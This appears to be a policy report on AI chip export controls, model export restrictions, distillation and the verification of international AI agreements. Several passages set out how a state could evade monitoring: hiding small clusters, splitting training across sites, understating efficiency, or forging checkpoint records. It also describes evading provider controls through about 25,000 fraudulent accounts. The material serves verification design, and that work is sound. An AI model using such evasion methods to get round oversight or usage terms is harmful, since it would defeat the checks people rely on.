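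Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved nearly 880,000 by May, according to licensing data that a House committee published in November (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips although it was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, so by that measure the approved chips would exceed Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

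The checks on buyers were sometimes weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a New York Times investigation which found that the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building near Beijing. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front, which would mean that the people behind it had a licence to buy the chips and did not need to smuggle them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports the Commerce Department's reply that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

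Most of the approved chips do not seem to have reached mainland China. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to favour domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

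### Scarcity and substitution

The controls have probably held Chinese developers back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, but adding Epoch's median estimate for them would raise it only to about 8 per cent. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10<sup>26</sup>.

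China's own chip production has not made up for the chips restricted by export controls. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. American controls on chipmaking equipment are part of the reason. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concluded that these controls had delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years.

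RAND also expected the controls to strengthen parts of China's chip industry, because they gave developers a reason to buy local products and the government a reason to subsidise them. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged that by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the market and the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia.

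These findings are compatible. The chip controls created customers for Huawei, while the equipment controls limited how much it could make for them. It is hard to say how much of the substitution would have happened anyway, since China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022. Beijing is willing to hold back H200s that its own companies want, which suggests that it now accepts a shortage to build up its chip industry. For 2026, there is better evidence of scarcity than of successful substitution, but that could change if Chinese factories learn to work around the equipment controls.

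A national chip shortage may have little effect on a covert state programme. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 30,000 H100s for 96 days. That number of chips is less than 5 per cent of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, and about 1 per cent of the 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes to China, including rented Western capacity. A government could therefore supply one secret project by giving it priority, if necessary by taking chips from its own companies. The controls limit how many projects of that size a country can run at once.

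### How a letter suspended two models

A government can act much faster against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them. Anthropic suspended both models. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions that month, according to National Law Review.

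The words "foreign person" made the order very broad. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. An ordinary account shows an email address and payment method but not citizenship. A provider that cannot tell foreign users from American ones therefore has to suspend everyone to be sure of complying.

The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, the official journal of US rules. BIS had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and the only public record was Nvidia's announcement to investors of a $5.5 billion charge. Such letters are quick and can target one product, which is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous the day after its release. But other developers cannot read the letter to learn what they must avoid, and the public cannot tell whether the government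 is treating similar companies alike.

The United States briefly had a published control on models. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, including models trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the control on weights in November 2026. The June letter reportedly relied on older powers over military and intelligence uses, which were not part of that rule.

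Anthropic complied, so the June case is good evidence that a state can stop a cooperative domestic developer, though this did some harm to customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Subsidiaries and distillation

Chinese companies can use American models through subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents were on the Pentagon's list, but the subsidiaries could still legally buy the services. The chip rules depend on a subsidiary's ultimate parent, so the same Singapore company could lawfully use an American model but not buy the chips to run one.

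Each developer sets its own limits, so a company that one developer turns away can try another with looser limits. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its terms.

Such access is especially valuable to a company that wants to distil the model. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few months. A provider might notice nothing unusual in any one account and would have to look for features shared across thousands of them, such as payment details, timing or similar questions.

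OpenAI suspended users connected with Alibaba over similar suspicions. Suspending accounts stops further collection but does not recover the answers already collected. It is also hard to prove that a particular model learned from those answers, because two models may resemble each other if both learned from public text that contains many AI-written answers.

That difficulty affects the investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The investigation could lead to sanctions. The Atlantic Council describes the claim that Moonshot drew on American companies' technology as speculation. Investigators would need account records linking the company to the collection, or distinctive errors that its model had copied. If they found enough evidence, sanctions could hurt Moonshot's business abroad.

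A release rule does not prevent distillation, since the customer trains a copy on the outputs of a model that has passed its tests. If the copy is an open-weight model, it may have the original's dangerous abilities without the safeguards that helped the original pass.

### Encryption and spyware

Governments have tried to control the export of code before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The United States then treated strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export, scan and run.

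The controls had more effect on commercial products. Software companies sold versions with weaker encryption abroad because they risked losing customers and licences. The US government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000. Published weights are much like PGP, although running a very large model takes expensive hardware and running PGP did not.

Spyware resembles a hosted model more closely, since its sellers usually stay in contact with customers to provide updates and support. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate their export controls. Some states never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council found that sellers set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid the restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers.

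The Atlantic Council recommends tracking owners, investors and key staff as well as company names. This would help against front companies, which New Matrix may be, but much less against a programmer who publishes code for free.

### China's draft controls on models

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on AI. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would prohibit some exports, including certain tools that generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. Others, including the core technology of leading models, would need a licence.

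A model would qualify as leading if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in a public evaluation of qualities such as performance, safety or usage.

The size test matters because many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. A hypothetical model with 3 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. The model would be far below the first threshold but well above the second. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with over 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, but that model might still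 meet the third test. The third test is vague because ranking bodies disagree and the draft does not choose one.

China had not adopted the draft by early December. Comments closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, states that the final scope is still undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published two days later, also treats the draft as a proposal.

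Under the part that took effect immediately, exporters have had to register since 16 October before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, even if the deal was already under way. A company might not avoid this requirement by moving abroad. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign ownership to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Beijing then had the takeover reversed.

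The government therefore gains information about exports before it has to decide which to allow. It is less clear whether registration covers publishing weights. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports that officials have also proposed automatic licences for some open-source releases and for Chinese companies running models on their own clouds abroad. If those licences are easy to get, the final rule may not hinder most publication.

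Technology that is already public would be exempt, as encryption code eventually was in the United States. This exemption gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The draft also applies only to what leaves China, so a Chinese ministry could train a model of any size for its own use without a licence.

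## Finding a hidden AI programme

Other governments can learn about a covert state programme only from its physical and financial traces, or from somebody who knows about it. Such a programme would usually break no rule today, but states are unlikely to accept a treaty on training or internal use unless they think they could detect a rival breaking it.

### What a secret programme leaves behind

A large programme has to buy chips, keep them powered and cooled, and build or adapt a place to hold them. It has to pay builders and suppliers, and the people who run the site learn something about its purpose. A state can probably hide any one of these traces, but hiding all of them for years is harder.

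Wasil and colleagues sort their ten detection methods into three groups by how much cooperation each method needs. National technical means need none from the suspected state. They include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Whistleblowers also belong in this group, because a state can receive a tip without its rival's consent. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to permit inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Hardware-dependent methods use features inside the chips, such as location tracking, so they need an agreement that covers the chipmakers.

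Most of these methods have worked for other purposes. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to question the official figures. A bank's report of suspicious payments in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Nvidia once sold graphics cards that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Similar features might report unauthorised training, but the millions of AI chips already in use do not have them.

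National technical means matter most in the search for an undeclared site, because inspectors cannot visit a building they do not know about and a chip that stays offline sends no data. Inspectors can visit chip factories, however, because there are few of them and their locations are well known.

### Counting the chips

If inspectors knew how many AI chips existed and who owned nearly all of them, they could work out the most that a secret programme might have. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt this in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), using data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China without identifying each owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of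 the untraced chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is less firm than it looks, partly because the last million is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, though it is of the same order as Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. The limit also depends on owners telling the truth. A government could take chips from a domestic company already listed as their owner without changing the total. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch had identified the buildings for only about 3 million chips, 15 per cent of the world's total, although it looked only for large sites and a wider search would find more.

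New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that worked, a secret programme would have to rely on chips that its government had hidden before the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips failed, though nobody has a good estimate of how fast.

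*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over searching for data centres. More than 80 per cent of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a register of every medium-sized data centre would mostly list irrelevant sites. Some of these would be running classified government networks, and states would resist letting foreigners in.

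A discrepancy in the chip count is only a lead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends investigating suspicious results before taking enforcement action. A company may have lost its records or sold chips to a buyer that went bankrupt, and neither would show that a government had a secret laboratory.

Estimates of how many chips would escape a monitoring regime vary widely. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, but stresses that nobody knows.

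### What shows from outside

Satellites are good at finding the largest data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst using images with a resolution of 50 centimetres can see the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers. A series of images also shows how fast construction is progressing. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images showed activity that did not match company announcements.

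That work focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). The images do not show chips inside buildings, and a smaller data centre in an existing building may have none of the usual outward signs.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling equipment becomes less conspicuous as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

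The table gives their ratings for three physical methods. "Hidden" means that the operator is actively trying to conceal the site.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works; partly works if hidden | Works; fails if hidden | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | Works; partly works if hidden | Works; fails if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Fails |
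| Electricity records | Works; partly works if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Fails |

Satellites can observe a state's territory without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and investigators need a utility's help to get electricity records. A state hiding a programme can refuse both, and it can also keep its power use out of those records by generating its own electricity. Permits, sales records and employees who talk provide further evidence, but smaller sites leave less of it because they involve fewer people and companies.

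The apparent threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents rests largely on one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are not much evidence. Intelligence agencies may have better sensors and analysts, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample.

The number of places to check also rises steeply below the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team that visited ten a day could finish the larger sites in one to five months, but would need three to eight years to visit every site above 0.1 MW. Even that would cover only buildings that somebody has already labelled as data centres.

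Scher and Thiergart think a state that had 5,000 H100 chips could probably hide a cluster of them. The cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as around 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule out that it could be done.

A state would be more likely to hide a large cluster underground or in a disguised industrial building than under the sea, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Satellites would have little chance of detecting the heat from an operating underwater site, but building and maintaining it would involve shipyards and specialised vessels that outsiders can watch.

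Repairs would be the greatest difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Secret sites on land would need frequent repairs too, so technicians and spare parts would have to keep coming and going.

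### What hidden chips could do

A small cluster is easier to hide but takes longer to train a model. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so a run of C operations on n chips takes

t = C / (n × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) seconds.

The table applies this to a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times the threshold in California's law. The last column shows the case where better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with one ninth of the computation.

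| Hidden chips | Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time with one ninth of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 161 days |
| 5,000 | 8 years | 322 days |

With today's methods, a government with 500,000 hidden chips, the top of the MIRI researcher's range, could finish a run of this size in a month. With 10,000, the bottom of the range, it would need four years, during which the chips would be wearing out and somebody might reveal the programme. A verification system that could reliably find every cluster above 10,000 chips would therefore prevent a quick secret run, unless the state could pool several smaller clusters.

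The reduction to one ninth comes from an estimate, cited by Scher and Thiergart, that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, and so nine times more efficient over two years. A team with 10,000 chips that waited two years and then trained for 161 days would finish about a year and a half earlier than if it had started immediately with today's methods.

Better methods might come more slowly under a treaty that also restricted research, and the secret team would have to learn or invent them. Developers with more chips could use the same methods to build stronger systems, so a small programme might never catch up with the frontier. That would reassure a government worried about losing its lead, but it would do little to reassure one worried about a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because the computation needed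 to reach that level keeps falling.

A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could do this with a large run, though it would be less efficient and need more staff. Suppose a state split 100,000 chips between 20 sites and this lengthened the run by 30 per cent, from 145 days to 188. None of the sites would be large enough for satellites to recognise reliably.

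But every extra site gives outsiders another chance to discover the programme. If there are 20 sites and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being found, the chance that outsiders find at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 per cent. They might still struggle to prove that one modest cluster was part of something larger.

A government that stole a finished model would avoid the longest computation and need far less computing to adapt the model. Scher and Thiergart cite research suggesting that developers may need many years to secure their weights against the most capable states. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but 5,000 hidden chips could do that much in 14 hours. Satellites and chip counts would be of little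 use for detecting this, and the best chance might be for the developer to notice the theft.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could expose a site too small for satellites to recognise, because some people will know what it does. According to the notes to the draft treaty, foreign intelligence may miss work inside military facilities, but staff on a secret project may fear superintelligence and report the project. Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblowing could still work when a developer divides its computing between small sites.

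*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who reports wrongdoing and why, using cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Money was a factor in 27 per cent of cases, although rewards were rarely available.

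At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That would be soon enough to expose a four-year training run, but perhaps not a 145-day one. A first report may also achieve nothing. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their own organisation, who in a covert state programme might be responsible for keeping the secret. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

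These figures do not show how likely an insider is to speak, because Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. It leaves out people who stayed silent or were not believed. Intelligence was the most common industry, at 20 per cent, so official secrecy does not always keep people quiet. But nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and an engineer in an authoritarian state's military laboratory may have no newspaper, court or legislator to turn to. Rahman considers whistleblowing a strong countermeasure against private groups but a weak one against states.

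A programme is harder to keep secret when more people work on it. If each of 500 employees has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of reporting the programme in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.998<sup>500</sup> ≈ 63 per cent. With 50 employees it falls to about 10 per cent. A government can reduce the risk further by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little. AI may also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years, which would leave fewer people who could report a programme.

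Fear of retaliation is a serious obstacle to whistleblowing. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and 13 per cent received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting, visas for foreign informants, and enough staff to process the tips. They also recommend rewards modelled on those of American financial regulators, which pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information.

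A share of the penalty is a suitable reward for an employee who reports a company, but a government may never pay a fine for a secret ministry project. A foreign government or treaty body would then have to offer something else, such as a fixed payment. Scher suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family as well, since relatives who remain at home are an obvious target for retaliation.

A state can also stop its staff from contacting outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person interviews, so that employees can speak without arranging a secret meeting. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. This would protect the employee from foreign pressure, but few people would reveal a state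 secret in front of one of that state's officials.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly order their staff to report secret AI projects, even ones that a superior has approved. The director of the CIA gave a similar order in 1973 about activities outside the agency's charter. A government could give the order while continuing a secret programme, so rivals should not take it as proof of good faith. The order could still give a hesitant employee a justification for speaking.

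### Intelligence services

Intelligence agencies can look for a programme without waiting for someone to come forward. Scher distinguishes watching known people and organisations from searching for unknown ones. For known targets, agencies can intercept communications, follow payments for chips or recruitment, and cultivate informants. The task is manageable because relatively few people can advance frontier AI, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. If dozens of them left their jobs for an employer nobody could identify, an agency would have good reason to investigate.

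Searching for an unknown group is much harder. Agencies would use many of the same methods as in past searches for secret weapons programmes, but Scher points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Intercepting network traffic may not help much, since most of a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the data centre.

Public records can narrow the search. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88 had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in showing that such intelligence is valuable. A tie to the military does not show that an organisation is training a secret model, but the list would give an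 agency a sensible place to start.

Better AI may make human sources more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but flood agencies with noise and disinformation. An informant who has been inside a suspected site could answer questions that thousands of images could not. However, counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make informants harder to recruit and protect.

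Scher lists lie detectors as another possible aid, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers belong to a secret project, and a test catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 16 project members and 998 innocent people. A positive result might justify a further conversation, but treating it as evidence of guilt would be unfair.

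An agency that finds a programme may be unwilling to explain how, because doing so could expose an informant or an intercepted line. The draft treaty would create a body to collect intelligence from all its members and keep it confidential. For this to work, agencies would have to trust a body that also served their rivals.

An inspection could turn secret intelligence into evidence that a state can show to others. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has yet used this power. A similar rule for AI would let a government name a suspicious building without revealing the source of its intelligence, though a delay in admitting inspectors could give the operators time to remove or alter records.

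### Combining the evidence

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose satellites have a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular programme, financial intelligence 40 per cent and whistleblowers 20 per cent. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 per cent.

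A search that finds nothing is also informative. If a government starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that its rival has a secret programme, and the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.1 × 0.336) / (0.1 × 0.336 + 0.9) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 per cent.

The calculation is optimistic because the methods often fail for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent, but they rate both as less effective for smaller sites. A government that takes care to hide a building will probably also disguise its payments and vet its staff.

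Suppose half of all secret programmes are careless and half are well hidden. The three methods find careless programmes 60, 80 and 40 per cent of the time and never find well-hidden ones, so their average success rates are still 30, 40 and 20 per cent. The chance that all three miss a careless programme is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.048, and they always miss a well-hidden one. The overall chance of a miss is (0.048 + 1) / 2 = 0.524, so the combined chance of detection falls from 66 to 48 per cent. A search that finds nothing then lowers the 10 per cent suspicion only to 5.5 per cent.

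Searching again with the same methods would then achieve very little. A second empty search would reduce the suspicion to 1.2 per cent if the methods were independent, but only to about 5.3 per cent in the mixed case, because nearly all the programmes that the first search misses are well hidden. The government would do better to spend its money on a method that fails for different reasons. Chip accounting is a good candidate, because it can reveal that chips are missing even if the building is hidden and the staff are loyal.

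False alarms limit what a government can do with a positive result. If the original search, with its 66 per cent chance of detection, also wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent states, a positive result raises the probability that a state has a hidden programme from 10 per cent to about 60 per cent. That is enough to justify demanding an inspection, but there is still about a 40 per cent chance that the state is innocent.

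## Checking declared sites without exposing secrets

A government that declares a data centre tells its rivals where the chips are, but it can still lie about what they are doing. It might claim that 30,000 chips are running a public chatbot when they are training a military model. It might also report one training run honestly and leave out another on the same machines. Inspectors could not tell whether the declaration was accurate by walking round the building.

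In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues list four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The site did the computing that its owner declared.
- The declared models, data and code meet the rule.
- The site did no other large-scale computing.
- The state has no undeclared sites.

Only the first three concern declared sites. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but an unreported run only 20 per cent of the time, a well-informed cheat would choose the unreported run.

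### One training run, from declaration to test

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a secretariat run by both countries would check them. Suppose a company declares the run from the earlier example, which used 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 30,000 H100 chips over 96 days.

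The declaration would cover the training code, the data and the finished weights, which no company would willingly show to a rival government. A company could instead hand over a hash of each file, which would reveal any later substitution but nothing useful about the contents. Inspectors would examine the files only inside a sealed system that runs agreed checks and releases little more than the results.

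Hashes commit the company to one account of its training but don't show that the account is true. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The site would therefore keep its own records during training. The chips could log their work and sign each entry with a secret key, which would expose later changes. To reveal whether the company had deleted the entries for a second run, each chip could also count its entries in secure storage. A log with 999 entries and a counter at 1,000 would show that one was missing.

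Next, inspectors would compare the declared work with what the site could have done. A run of C operations should need

H = C / (R × u) chip-hours,

where R is the number of operations a chip can perform in an hour at its peak and u is the fraction of that peak it achieves. For an H100, R is about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. At 40 per cent of peak, the declared run needs about 69 million chip-hours. The site had 30,000 × 24 × 96 ≈ 69 million, so the declaration accounts for all of its capacity.

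Inspectors do not know the efficiency u, which Baker and colleagues put at around 50 per cent for much current training. A company that reached 50 per cent but claimed 40 would finish the declared run in 56 million chip-hours and could use the remaining 13.5 million for a secret run of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the European threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors could assume 50 per cent for everyone, but then an honest company that managed only 40 would seem to be hiding 13.5 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such companies technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

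Inspectors would also repeat part of the training. Developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors could pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the segment of training between each pair on chips they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. If the developer had forged a tenth of the segments, a random check of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of finding at least one forgery.

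The time needed to check a run depends on how finely the company divides it. With 1,000 segments, repeating 30 of them would occupy 1,000 trusted H100s for 87 days. With 100,000 segments, repeating 30 would take the same chips 21 hours, but the company would have to store 100 times as many checkpoints.

Random checks are likely to miss a single false segment. A company might splice together the records of two different training runs, so that only the segment containing the join is false. Checking 30 of 1,000 segments at random would find it only 3 per cent of the time. Inspectors would do better to apply a test that needs little computation to every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. They could also require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which would defeat forgeries that depend on carefully arranged data. But a random order is impossible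 when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

Finally, inspectors would test the finished model for dangerous abilities. They would have to confirm that the weights they tested came from the declared run and were the weights the company then used.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would provide backup if one failed.

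| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Exists, but a state could probably defeat current versions | Stronger designs, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | In development | New hardware, and a way to infer from the data which program ran |
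| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted chips repeat some of the work | In development | Sensors at each site, a trusted cluster and better estimates of efficiency |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a false declaration safely | Could start at short notice | Protected channels and rewards |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declared work | Could start at short notice | The state's consent to regular access |
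| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence that contradicts the declaration | Already in use | Sources inside or near the programme |

The layer built into the chips would give the most complete view, because the chips would record the code and data they process. It depends on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. It could also use Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this.

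Existing chip security features were designed for commercial customers, and many have failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so flawed chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that many AI chips.

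Separate devices avoid some of this expense, because engineers can attach them to existing machines and both governments can examine the design. The most useful place to tap is the connection between individual chips, but it carries terabytes of data a second through proprietary hardware. A tap between servers is easier to build and would receive about 100 gigabytes a second. That would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

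The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed a false declaration. Inspectors could show an engineer the part of the declaration that covers her work and ask whether it is accurate. She could answer without knowing about the rest of the project. Automation and secrecy between teams would weaken this check, as they would at a hidden site.

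The layers support one another because a state would need people's help to defeat a technical check. To build a weakness into a chip, for example, it would need designers and factory staff to cooperate, and any of them could reveal the plan. However, the six layers are not fully independent, because both kinds of external device need trusted chips to analyse what they collect. A flaw in those chips could weaken two layers at once.

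### How long the tools would take

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their four pessimistic assumptions are:

- Developers can split training between distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need checking too.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
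- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

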